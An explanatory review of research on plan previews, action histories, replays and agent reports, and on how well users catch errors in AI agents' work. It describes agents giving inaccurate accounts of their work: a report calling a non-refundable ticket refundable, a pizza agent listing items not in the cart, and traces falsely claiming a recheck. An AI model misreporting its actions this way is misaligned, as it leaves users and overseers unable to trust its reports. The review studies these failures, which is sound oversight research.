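# Plan previews, action histories and replays: do they help users judge AI agents?

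## What users are shown of an agent's work, and how their judgment is measured

An AI agent is a system, usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out a task through a series of actions such as clicking, searching, editing files or running commands. A run is one such series, from the user's request to the agent's last message. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm tried a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI, and eight of them wanted to do other things while it ran and come back to review.

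Instead of the run itself, products therefore show users a plan beforehand, messages and requests during the work, or a history, recording or written report afterward. These displays are useful if they help people accept good work and reject bad work, but they may mostly add reading and make people feel safer than they are.

### One errand, six displays

Suppose a user, Ana, asks an agent to buy her a train ticket to Vienna for Friday. The train must arrive before noon, and the ticket must be refundable. The railway sells two fares on a train that arrives at 11:25. The Flex fare costs €64 and is refundable. The Saver fare costs €41 and allows free date changes but no refund. The agent mistakes free date changes for refundability and buys the Saver, so the ticket meets Ana's first condition but not her second.

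Before the run, Ana sees a plan preview, a readable list of the steps the agent intends to take: open the railway's site, search for Friday trains arriving before noon, pick the cheapest refundable fare, and ask before paying. If the agent had misread her request and written "leaving before noon", she could have corrected it here. But the plan is good, and the agent's actual mistake comes later. Users can often edit plan previews. In plan mode, the coding agent Claude Code ordinarily explores the project and writes a plan without changing the source files. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can then approve the plan, change it in a text editor, or send it back with comments.

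The agent then shows progress messages such as "Searching Friday trains", "Three trains arrive before noon" and "Comparing fares". Some products also show the browser live. Ana may or may not be watching. In its training material for ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer tasks, OpenAI tells users that they can follow along, steer the work, or return when the result is ready.

The agent then pauses to ask permission for one action: "Pay €41 for one ticket to Vienna, Friday, arriving 11:25?" OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes such approval requests before actions that are hard to undo or that commit the user to something, and advises checking the website, the recipient, the date or reservation details, and the price. Ana checks the website, the date and the price, finds them in order, and approves. The request doesn't mention refunds. Many users would not see a routine request. Recent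 versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in a mode where, according to Anthropic, a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place.

Afterward, Ana can open the action history, a readable, fourteen-line list of the agent's steps. One line reads "Selected the refundable fare", with "click: Saver" beneath it in smaller type.

Ana can also open a replay, which lets her step through the finished run as video, screenshots or a timeline. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, offers one for browser agents, and its *Live view and session replay (console)* describes a video player with a timeline and a panel of visited pages, from which the viewer can jump to a given moment. If Ana pauses on the fare page, she can read "Free changes. No refund." under the button the agent clicked. A replay shows only what its images captured, and OpenAI warns that the last browser screenshot sometimes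 appears blank even when the task succeeded.

The user may read the final report last, but she more likely reads it first. It is the agent's own message about what it did and what resulted, such as "Your refundable ticket to Vienna is booked. You arrive on Friday at 11:25. Total €41."

In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues sorted the features of existing agents into categories that include explainability and user control. Plan previews and approval requests fall under both, because users can read them and can also stop the agent at that point. Users get a history, replay or report only after the agent has acted, for example by spending their money.

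### What the agent writes and what software records

The comment "Selected the refundable fare" and the entry "click: Saver" appear next to each other on the screen, but the agent wrote the comment and the software around it recorded the click. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) makes this distinction for coding agents. It describes each session as leaving a stated plan and a closing self-report, both written by the agent, and a log of executed actions. The scaffold, the program that carries out the agent's tool calls, records each call in the log as it happens, so the log can be used to check both the plan and the report. In the 5,851 developer sessions studied, the report referred to only about one action in eleven.

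A coding agent's log is detailed. According to *Anatomy of a Claude Code session*, a developer's blog post, it records every tool call and every result, including file contents and error messages, with a timestamp on each line. A comparable log of Ana's errand would include the click on "Saver", the payment and, if the software saved page text, the words "No refund". Someone would still have to compare those words with what Ana asked for to judge whether the agent had done the errand correctly.

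Action histories mix the two kinds of material, and users do not always know which they are reading. One participant in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues was ordering a pizza with side dishes through Magentic-UI. The text on screen listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser's cart held two.

A more polished display can have the same fault. For a later experiment, the researchers wrote a checklist of task requirements by hand, following the agent's reasoning, so a requirement the agent wrongly described as met got a green check mark. Ana would have seen one beside "refundable". Steel, which sells hosted browsers for agents, advertises a display that avoids this problem. Its *Agent Traces* describes a timeline, linked to video, that draws on the browser session and leaves out the agent's claims about it.

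Research papers often use "trace" for all of this, but with different meanings. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues use it for everything the product shows about the run, including screenshots. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use "procedural trace" for a written account of the steps the agent claims to have taken, which may not match what it did. One version of their traces contains a false claim that the agent rechecked the condition that fails. A finding about claimed steps can't be applied to recorded steps without further evidence.

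### Three decisions, and trust as distinct from reliance

Ana decides whether to let the agent start, whether to accept the ticket it bought, and whether to give it a similar errand again. She can use the plan preview to decide whether to let it start, and she decides again about a single step when the agent requests approval. She can use the history, the replay and the report to decide whether to accept the ticket. Whether she delegates again depends on everything she saw and on how the trip went.

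Acceptance is the easiest of these to study, because a researcher can show people finished runs with known answers and ask, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did, "Is this result correct?" In practice, though, users also decide whether a flawed result is good enough. One participant in their first study noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and called that good enough. Another saw that the agent was not on the official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. A study that asks only about correctness would count a user who accepts work despite seeing an error as having caught it.

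The standard account of trust comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and control rooms. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the person's behaviour, which trust influences but does not determine. An operator may trust a system and not use it because there is no time to switch it on or the effort outweighs the gain. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. Ana may have little trust in the agent and still accept the ticket because she has a meeting in four minutes.

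*Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, contrasts this definition of trust as an attitude with another widely cited one, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which treats trust as an intention, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable. In the paper's account, the intention results from weighing the attitude against perceived risk. In studies of agents, a trust questionnaire and a count of accepted results therefore measure different things, and a display can change one without changing the other.

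Lee and See describe people trusting automation both too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. With agents, the matching errors are overreliance, accepting wrong work, and underreliance, rejecting right work. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. If the agent gets eight of Ana's errands in ten right and she believes it does, her trust is perfectly calibrated, but she may still have no idea that today's ticket is wrong. For agents, reliance calibration here is a stricter requirement, that she must accept each piece of work when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

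Their model also includes a feedback loop, in which the user relies on the automation, a display shows her some of what it then does, and what she takes from the display affects how much she trusts the automation next time. Ana's willingness to delegate again depends on this loop. If the report wrongly persuades her that the ticket is refundable and she never needs the refund, the error doesn't change her opinion of the agent. Researchers cannot observe this loop in a one-hour session with finished runs, so evidence on repeat delegation has to come from other kinds of studies.

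### Counting caught errors and false alarms

When researchers know which results are right, they can sort each judgment by whether the result was right and whether the user flagged or accepted it. The detection rate is the share of wrong results that users flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of right results that they flag. Overreliance is the share of wrong results that users accept, so if they flag 60% of wrong results, overreliance is 40%. The false alarm rate measures underreliance.

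The method comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people detect faint signals in noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who supervise AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as a detection task and sets out preconditions for doing it well, including that the relevant cues are accessible and timely and that the person can notice them. Ana's approval request contained no cue about refunds, so reading it more carefully would not have helped her. The action history did contain one, but it was easy to miss because it was in small type on one of fourteen lines.

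The theory assumes that each result gives the user some degree of suspicion, that wrong results tend to give more of it than right ones, and that the user flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. It then separates how well the user can tell wrong from right from how readily she flags. The measure of telling apart is d′ (read "d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A user who flags right and wrong results at the same rate has a d′ of zero, however many she flags. A larger d′ means that right and wrong results look more different to her.

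Now suppose researchers show people forty finished ticket errands, half of them wrong, with one of two displays. The figures are invented.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tickets flagged, of 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Right tickets flagged by mistake, of 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 40% | 10% |
| Correct judgments, of 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
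| d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 |

Accuracy and d′ are the same for both displays, so people using display A are no better at telling good tickets from bad. They are more suspicious, catching six more wrong tickets but also needlessly rejecting six more good ones. Signal detection theory measures this tendency with the criterion c, which is minus half the sum of the two z values. A lower c means a stronger lean toward rejecting, and here c is about −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B. Reporting accuracy alone would make the displays look equivalent.

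Which display is better for Ana depends on how much each kind of error harms her. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) includes in its calculation a value for each of the four outcomes and the probability that there is anything to detect. That probability matters a lot, because researchers usually plant far more errors than a decent agent makes. If the rates in the table stay the same but only ten tickets in a hundred are wrong, Display A produces 45 flags, nine of them real errors, and 63% accuracy. Display B produces 15 flags, six of them real errors, and 87% accuracy. Somebody who accepted every ticket unread would be 90% accurate, with a d′ of zero.

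Papers define a "hit" differently, so their reported figures need careful reading. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm, and includes only cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI. Under the opposite convention, a hit is rejecting incorrect advice and a false alarm is rejecting correct advice. In a plain accept-or-reject task, d′ is the same under both conventions, but a high false alarm rate is a sign of gullibility under the first and of suspicion under the second.

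People can also reject a result for the wrong reason. Ana, for example, might refuse her ticket because she dislikes early trains. Chen and colleagues therefore checked whether each rejection named the condition that was violated, and 98% did. Their judges were five language models, not people, but the check would work equally well on human answers. People also do not always want to say yes or no. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the option "Insufficient information to confirm", and had to decide for each task when that answer counted as correct.

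Small samples can produce rates of 0% or 100%, whose z is infinite, so analysts substitute a slightly less extreme value. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), for example, replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials.

In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve people judged 48 finished runs with the ordinary Magentic-UI trace and 48 with a redesigned one. Half of the results in each condition were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference the researchers did not consider meaningful. The published means imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results in both conditions. The whole gain came from two right results that people flagged as wrong with the old trace and nobody flagged with the new one. With the 0.5/n substitution, those two judgments raise d′ from about 1.5 to about 2.1, even though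 people caught no more wrong results.

### Confidence, split by who was right

Participants in the same study rated their confidence in each answer on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rose from 4.17 with the old display to 4.60 with the new one.

Confidence changed differently for right and wrong results, which the average doesn't show. People's confidence in the right results they accepted fell slightly, from 5.05 with the old display to 4.71 with the new one, while their confidence in the wrong results they accepted rose from 3.64 to 4.82. People using the old display were therefore less sure of the wrong results than of the right ones, and that doubt might have led some of them to check again. With the new display, people were about equally sure of both. The evidence is thin, with only 11 wrong acceptances in each condition and a confidence interval on the effect that runs from almost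 nothing to very large.

Higher confidence is good when it is limited to correct judgments. A display gives false reassurance if it raises users' confidence without making them better at telling correct work from incorrect work. To detect this, a study has to report confidence separately for right and wrong judgments. An overall average, or a questionnaire item asking whether the display made people feel in control, cannot distinguish users who checked the work well from those who were falsely reassured.

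### What the display is compared with

Studies also differ in what they compare a display with. Some compare it with no display, for example by giving Ana either the final report alone or the report plus the action history. Others compare two displays, such as a history and a replay. Only a study with a no-display group can show whether a history is worth having. When a study compares only two displays, one can do better than the other even if both lead people to judge the work less well than they would from the report alone, or take minutes to read without helping.

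Control groups with "no display" usually still see something, because users need to see a result to judge it. If that result comes in a confident final report, the control group is also reading the agent's narration. Chen and colleagues included a condition with the recommendation and the evidence but no account of how the agent reached it, which let them measure the effect of adding that account, at least on model judges. As the trace grew more detailed, false alarms on correct work rose from 58% to 96% in the most susceptible of the five judges, while detection stayed above 99% across all five.

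The experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared a redesigned display with the old layout. Both showed the full text trace, the screenshots and the final answer, so the results bear on whether the redesign improves on the old layout, but not on whether either improves on the answer alone. Participants could also use the web, and many did the task themselves, which the researchers suspect reduced the difference between the two conditions. Someone who has just looked up the fare on the railway's own site can judge Ana's ticket correctly without either display.

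## Plan previews as a way for users to say what they want

Ana told the agent that she needed a refundable ticket and an arrival before noon. Many people give an agent much less detail. Someone who types only that she wants a household budget has not mentioned the period it should cover, her sources of income or whether she wants a chart, and she may not have thought about them. If the agent starts work immediately, it has to guess these details.

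Plan mode, which keeps an agent from changing anything until the user approves its plan, is now a standard feature of coding tools. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues built one for Microsoft Excel and tested it with 24 people (*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, 2026). All six researchers work for Microsoft, which has since added a plan mode based on their findings to Excel Copilot, its spreadsheet agent.

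### How a plan mode works

Suppose the budget request arrives with plan mode switched on. The agent first reads the workbook and the conversation so far. It cannot edit anything, because an agent can act only through the tools the surrounding software gives it, and in plan mode these do not include editing tools. Kumar and colleagues first gave a single agent instructions for both planning and execution, but it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while planning. They then split the job between a planning agent and an acting agent that share one conversation. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a similar separation in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent whose plan mode has only read-only tools.

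If the request is ambiguous, the agent asks clarifying questions, in this case about the period and the income. The user answers in the chat and can skip any question she has no opinion on. The researchers told the agent never to repeat a question. If it still needs an answer, it makes an assumption and writes it into the plan.

The plan appears in its own pane as a list of at most seven steps, one sentence each, with no low-level technical detail. The user can add, delete, reword or reorder steps, or ask for changes in the chat. For example, she can remove a category for debt payments if she has no debts. When she is satisfied, she presses a button to run the whole plan or only the steps up to a point she chooses. The acting agent can read the plan but not rewrite it, and it marks each step as pending, in progress or done.

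In Ana's case, a written assumption such as "I will treat free date changes as refundable" would have exposed the mistake in seconds. But the agent writes down an assumption only when it notices an ambiguity. If it simply equates the two terms, it won't ask about them or list the assumption.

### Where designs differ

Two research systems go further and let the user and the agent work on the plan together, which their designers call co-planning. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents the web-browsing agent used in the pizza study, a prototype from Microsoft Research. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts an agent inside a document editor for scientists, where the plan appears as an editable list within the user's notes.

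| | Excel prototype | Magentic-UI | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plan appears | Agent asks questions if the request is ambiguous | Agent asks a question if the request is unclear | User picks one of several proposed plans |
| Length | At most seven one-sentence steps | Median of two steps on three benchmarks | Modelled on scientists' own plans |
| Direct editing | Add, delete, reword, reorder | Edit the steps or send a message | Edit, add, delete, and assign each step to user or agent |
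| Partial execution | Run up to a chosen step | Pause at any point | Run one step at a time, or all |
| Start of the run | User presses a button | User presses a button or types "accept" | User presses a button |

The length of a plan affects what users can do with it. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as computer programs, which would be more flexible, but chose plain sentences because users can understand them. Still, five of their twelve participants found the plans wordy or complained that a single step contained several ideas. Feng and colleagues found that the right length depends on the task. Scientists liked a full plan for a literature review, where they could predict the steps. For brainstorming, some preferred to plan one step at a time, because they did not know what they would want next until they saw the previous result.

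Partial execution addresses the same difficulty, since a user can look at half a budget and decide whether it is going the right way, but few products offer it. In June 2026 Kumar and colleagues compared their prototype with four coding tools (Claude Code, VS Code, Cursor and Cline) and a spreadsheet agent called Shortcut AI. All five planned without permission to edit, asked questions, and left it to the user to switch modes. None could run part of a plan, and none let users rearrange steps in the display itself, although Claude Code users can open the plan in a text editor. Long text is also hard to review in a terminal, so *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) moves plan review into a browser page, but the summary of the system reports no test with users.

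Letting users decide when to turn on planning also has a drawback, because they have to know which tasks are worth planning. Kumar and colleagues doubt that people without programming experience can always tell, and suggest that agents might propose planning when a task looks complex.

### The spreadsheet experiment

Each of the 24 participants in the Excel study did two tasks, one with plan mode and one with an agent that started editing immediately. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half the participants created a personal budget and a personal schedule. The other half analysed data, choosing a film from one large dataset and planning a holiday from another. The researchers balanced the order of tasks and tools. Participants used spreadsheets regularly and knew formulas, but almost none had used a spreadsheet agent. They had about 15 minutes per task and controlled a researcher's screen remotely.

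The researchers recorded every requirement that participants expressed in the conversations, such as an expense category or a price filter, and what prompted it. The table gives the averages per task.

| | Plan mode | Agent that acts at once |
|---|---|---|
| New requirements | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Further detail on an earlier requirement | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Requirements given in answer to a question | 4.1 | 0.2 |
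| Requirements given after seeing the plan | 0.7 | none |
| Requirements given after seeing the edited workbook | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Conversation turns | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Turns spent refining the workbook | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Minutes | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| Text generated by the model, in tokens | 11,000 | 17,000 |

People asked for about the same number of things with or without plan mode, but with it they asked earlier and in more detail. They answered 88 of the 99 questions the plan-mode agent asked. Without plan mode, they more often saw a workbook first and then said what was missing. Plan mode cut the turns spent on refinement by about a third, but planning took more turns than that saved, so people finished later. The model wrote less, presumably because it rebuilt less.

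Participants gave six times as many requirements when answering the agent's questions as after seeing its plan. Only ten of the 24 changed the first plan. Two edited it directly, and six used the button for partial execution. The study did not test an agent that asks questions and then starts without showing a plan, so it cannot measure how much the plan added beyond the questions.

The finished workbooks had similar content with and without plan mode. In the analysis tasks, people used a median of 4.5 columns of data with plan mode and 5 without it. In the creation tasks, the agent produced more material without plan mode, with a median of 10.5 tables per budget against 4.5, but most of the extra tables did not hold new kinds of information. Budgets had a median of 10.5 distinct features without plan mode and 9 with it, and many of the extra features in the schedules were legends and instructions.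 The researchers counted what the workbooks contained but did not check whether the sums were right.

Participants nonetheless preferred plan mode when a questionnaire asked them to choose between the two tools. They favoured it on enjoyment, exploration, expressiveness and whether the result was worth the effort, and on all four questions about working with the agent, including how well they could steer it. They also said it took more of their attention. Kumar and colleagues report no significance tests on these answers.

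The preference all but vanished when participants rated each workbook separately:

| Of 24 participants | Plan mode | Agent that acts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied with the spreadsheet | 22 | 23 |
| The spreadsheet was what they were aiming for | 19 | 20 |
| Felt creatively responsible for it | 16 | 14 |
| Called it very novel | 12 | 10 |
| Could have made it without the tool | 17 | 18 |

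One explanation is that the tasks were too short and easy for the results to differ, which the researchers list as a limitation. Another is that people liked having control even when they didn't use it. Fourteen participants praised the ability to edit or rearrange the steps, but only two did so. The training may also have biased the answers, since the researchers demonstrated plan mode's buttons and had little to demonstrate for a plain chat. Participants also explained their ratings aloud to the researcher who had just shown them both tools, so some may have been polite about the newer one. I would put more weight on the coded conversations than on the questionnaire.

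Planning also did not suit everyone, though the average obscures this. Participants who created a budget or schedule strongly preferred plan mode, while those who analysed data were neutral or leaned towards the other agent on several questions, including enjoyment. Nine participants who stated many requirements at the start of both tasks enjoyed the other agent more. Seven said it made gradual refinement easier or quicker, and one called it "more natural and freestyle." Ana had two clear conditions, so she might well have agreed with them.

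### What the co-planning studies measured

Mozannar and colleagues argue that planning with an agent should help because users can resolve an ambiguous request, add knowledge the agent lacks, plan better than the agent in some fields, and watch it less closely afterward. In their example of added knowledge, a user wants a charger for her laptop and knows that only the manufacturer's site sells the official one. Her request is clear, but the agent's plan to search Amazon is wrong for her.

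The first test of the system used GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, with a language model playing the user. Working alone, the agent completed 30.3% of 162 tasks. With a simulated user that had a human-written solution plan for each task, it completed 51.9%. Planning alone doesn't explain the gain, because the simulated user commented on the agent's plan, helped when the agent got stuck, and supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent gave none. At best, the result indicates how much good advice helps the agent, but it doesn't show whether real users would give such advice.

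Twelve real users took part in hour-long sessions. The tasks and several of the remarks are identical to those in the first study reported by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, so these appear to be the same sessions, and the two papers should not count as separate evidence. Seven participants edited the plan before the run, usually to add a preference. Ten changed it while the agent was working, with mixed success, and three complained that the agent had ignored their changes. Five wanted more clarifying questions. One said that an agent recommending restaurants should ask about her budget and whether she was vegan.

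The twelve participants gave Magentic-UI 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, though only five said they would like to use it often. None had used it before, which affected how they read plans. One said he was "generally quite lenient on the plans" because he did not yet have a clear picture of what the system could do.

Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with a chat window connected to the same agent, which ran on GPT-4o. Sixteen researchers, most of them doctoral students in computer science, used each system to work on open questions from their own projects. On a five-point scale, the median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 3 for the chat and 4 for Cocoa, and nobody rated Cocoa lower than the chat. Ease of use was rated 4.5 for the chat and 4 for Cocoa, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and general usefulness was rated 3.5 for both.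 As in the Excel study, people felt more in control but did not find the results more useful.

Cocoa let users edit both the plan and the agent's intermediate results, whereas the chat window had no plan to edit and users could correct results only by asking. The better steering could therefore come from the plan, the editable results, or moving back and forth between them. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that separating these would need stripped-down versions of the system. Their interviews suggest that moving between the two helped. One participant reran a paper search to cover venues he preferred, then changed the later steps to suit the results.

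In sessions of about 25 minutes, participants spent 54.1% of their time passively reading the output with the chat, compared with 33.6% with Cocoa. The share of time they spent editing results or completing steps themselves was 3.1% with the chat and 15.2% with Cocoa. Time spent on planning hardly changed.

Seven of the sixteen then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects. They kept more steps for themselves than they had in the lab, especially writing, close reading and deciding what was new in their work. One said the structured plan "made me think more carefully about what I'm actually trying to look for." This is the most direct account in any of these studies of a plan helping someone work out what she wanted, rather than express what she already knew.

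### The plans that developers keep

Programmers write longer plans than spreadsheet users see. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) searched 36,710 open-source projects for plan files stored in the folders that Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini would use, and found 85 in ten projects. The files averaged 876 words, and the longest had more than 5,000. Of the 85 files, 54 included steps for carrying out the change, 46 gave the names and locations of the code to change, and 40 had instructions for testing the result.

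The researchers found no plans devoted to clarifying requirements. Developers may still clarify them, because an agent usually settles such questions in conversation before it writes the plan. The files don't include that conversation or record how much a developer changed the plan before saving it. After saving, 78 of the 85 never changed again. The sample is also very narrow. It includes 66 files from a single Salesforce project, nearly all of them from one developer, and it misses every plan that stayed on somebody's own computer.

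Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and then analysed 102 discussion threads on Reddit. These developers used the plan as both the specification and the agent's first instruction, and they often revised it several times before letting the agent start. Some had the agent interview them until no questions remained. Others had one model write the plan and another criticize it. They wrote down both what the agent should do and what it must not do, such as rewriting a certain part of the code. Several claimed that a tight plan let the agent finish in a single pass, but nobody checked those claims against the code.

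### Settling requirements and finding faults

Reading a plan gives users a chance to supply information that only they have. One Magentic-UI participant got the wrong aquarium prices because the agent assumed he was not a resident of Washington State, and a question or a line in the plan could have corrected that beforehand. Another asked for weekend prices and the agent picked Monday's. A plan that correctly repeated his request would have looked fine, so he could find the error only by looking at what the agent did. A preview may therefore help people clarify what they want without making them any better at spotting what the agent gets wrong.

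The evidence that plan previews help users say what they want is reasonably good, though modest. In the Excel study, people using the planning agent gave more detail before it edited anything. But they named no more new requirements than they did with the other agent and ended up with similar workbooks, so planning affected the timing of their requests more than the results.

The second half is mostly untested. None of these researchers planted errors and counted how many people caught, so there are no detection or false alarm rates to compare, and the results they did measure have more than one possible explanation. Kumar and colleagues interpret the drop in refinement as a sign that planning produced workbooks closer to people's goals, but it could also mean that people who had already answered questions and approved a plan checked the result less carefully. The satisfaction ratings can't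 distinguish between these explanations, because a person who misses an error may be satisfied too. If anything, the ratings are evidence against the researchers' interpretation, since no more people said they got what they were aiming for with plan mode than without it.

Cocoa's usage counts have the same weakness. Participants made 28 edits across 86 plan steps and deleted about 16% of the papers, topics and other items that the agent returned. Feng and colleagues take the low deletion rate to suggest that the agent was reasonably precise, but that holds only if people noticed the bad items. During the week-long trial, one participant said the plan's search steps gave him "more faith that I was getting a good coverage of the field," but nobody measured the coverage. In the Magentic-UI sessions, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues checked whether user and agent together had completed each task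 correctly, but we can't tell from a correct result whether the user caught a mistake or the agent made none.

A plan written before the run does give the user something to check the result against, and 40 of the 85 plan files include testing instructions for that purpose. One of the Reddit developers said that when he reviews the work, he checks whether the agent built what was in the plan or added work nobody had requested. Ana could use her plan in the same way. It said to pick the cheapest refundable fare, so she could open the ticket and look for the word "refundable". But she would have to make that check herself, and the plan covers only what somebody thought to include. A developer in the observed group told Park and colleagues that a plan never captures all of his intent, and that he sees what the agent guessed only when he reviews the finished work.

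No one has yet compared how many errors people catch with and without an approved plan to refer to. None of these studies gave users a deliberately faulty plan. In the Excel study, 14 of the 24 participants accepted the first plan unchanged, but we can't tell whether the plans were good or the participants were lenient.

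## Whether users can tell a good plan from a bad one

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people plans for six everyday errands, three good and three faulty, and asked whether they trusted each one. People trusted the faulty plans about as often as the good ones, but this result depends on what was wrong with the plans and how the researchers scored the answers.

### How the experiment worked

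The errands were exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking return flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model used in early versions of ChatGPT, and worked in a simulation with no real money. Each plan had two to four numbered steps with details beneath them, and during the run the agent turned each numbered step into a single action, such as a payment or a booking.

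The experiment had a 2×2 design, with 60 to 64 people in each group. Half of the participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps, and the other half could not. Within each half, some people supervised the run and others let it proceed automatically. Supervisors saw each action before the agent took it and could approve it, comment on it or replace it with their own. Participants earned a £0.05 bonus for every good plan and every correct result.

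The researchers graded each plan from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that it covered every requirement and gave all the necessary details. Participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted the execution of the plan to give a correct outcome. The two were then combined into a score for calibrated trust in the plan:

CT = I(trust = yes, quality = 5) + I(trust = no, quality < 5)

I equals 1 if both conditions in the brackets hold and 0 if they don't. A person therefore scores 1 for trusting a good plan or distrusting a faulty one, and 0 otherwise.

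### What an average of 0.50 means

The four groups averaged 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50. He and colleagues conclude that letting users edit plans did not calibrate their trust. But half of the six plans were good, so a person who trusted all of them or none of them would also score 0.50, and someone who guessed at random would score 0.50 on average.

The results for each errand show which of these the participants resembled. The table covers the 63 participants who could neither edit the plan nor supervise the run.

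| Errand | Plan grade | CT score | Trusted the plan | Runs with a correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 0.11 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card | 3 | 0.21 | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | 3 | 0.10 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | 5 | 0.94 | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | 5 | 0.87 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 0.81 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 14% of people distrusted each of the three faulty plans (the CT score), and 13% distrusted each of the three good plans (one minus the CT score). If distrust counts as flagging a plan as faulty, these are the detection and false alarm rates, and d′ is about 0.06. People could hardly tell the faulty plans from the good ones, and they trusted most of both.

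The published averages imply that one group rejected 26 of 189 faulty plans and 24 of 189 good ones. Another group, which read the same plans and then supervised the run, rejected 22 of 192 faulty plans and 24 of 192 good ones. Together, the two groups rejected 48 of 381 faulty plans and 48 of 381 good ones.

The CT score hides this because its average is the same for a trusting user and a suspicious one. It also produces a misleading correlation of 0.72 between plan quality and calibrated trust, from which He and colleagues infer that people calibrate their trust better when the plan is good. If nearly everyone says yes to every plan, the formula gives high scores for good plans and low scores for faulty ones, whether or not anyone has noticed the difference. The correlation between plan quality and saying yes was 0.06.

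Scores are harder to interpret for people who could edit the plan, because their edits changed the grades. Someone who damaged a good plan and continued to trust it would drop from 1 to 0. This may explain why editing made a significant difference to the score on one errand, the alarms, where the groups that only read the plan scored 0.94 and 0.97 and the groups that edited it scored 0.80 and 0.90. He and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could separate the yes and no answers from the grades.

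### What was wrong with the faulty plans

In the currency errand, the customer wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan lists both transactions under one numbered step. Since the agent takes only one action per numbered step, it buys the euros and never sells the dollars. Splitting the step in two would fix this. A reader who doesn't know or has forgotten the one-action rule would think the plan was complete and correct.

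In the repair errand, the last step sends the customer the reservation number they asked for, but the researchers consider the step a fault because the agent has no tool for it. The credit card plan lacks a step for looking up the full card number, and the customer gave only the last five digits. According to the paper's appendix, the agent can't complete the errand without that step, yet 78% of the automatic runs were correct.

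These are faults in how a plan fits the agent's software, and none of the three plans reflects a misunderstanding of the request. So we can't tell from the experiment whether people would notice a plan with the wrong city, or one that put Ana on a train that leaves before noon instead of one that arrives before noon.

The score also doesn't match the question, because participants had to predict whether the run would turn out right but the researchers graded their answers by the quality of the plan. Trusting the credit card plan was a good prediction but scored 0. Trusting the plan for Japan scored 1, although 94% of the automatic runs went wrong.

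Participants would do no better if their answers were scored against the outcomes. If their answers were unrelated to how their own run happened to go, the 63 people in the table would average about 0.53, practically the same as someone who always said yes. They distrusted the credit card plan most often, at 21%, though it usually worked. Only 11% distrusted the currency plan, which always failed.

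The three faulty plans were also for the three errands that people in a pilot study had rated riskiest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a bad plan from the effect of higher stakes.

### Where taking part helped and where it hurt

The next table shows the share of correct outcomes in each of the four groups and the plan grades before and after editing. Where the two editing groups' average grades differed after editing, it gives both.

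| Errand | Grade as written | Grade after editing | Read only | Supervised | Edited | Edited and supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
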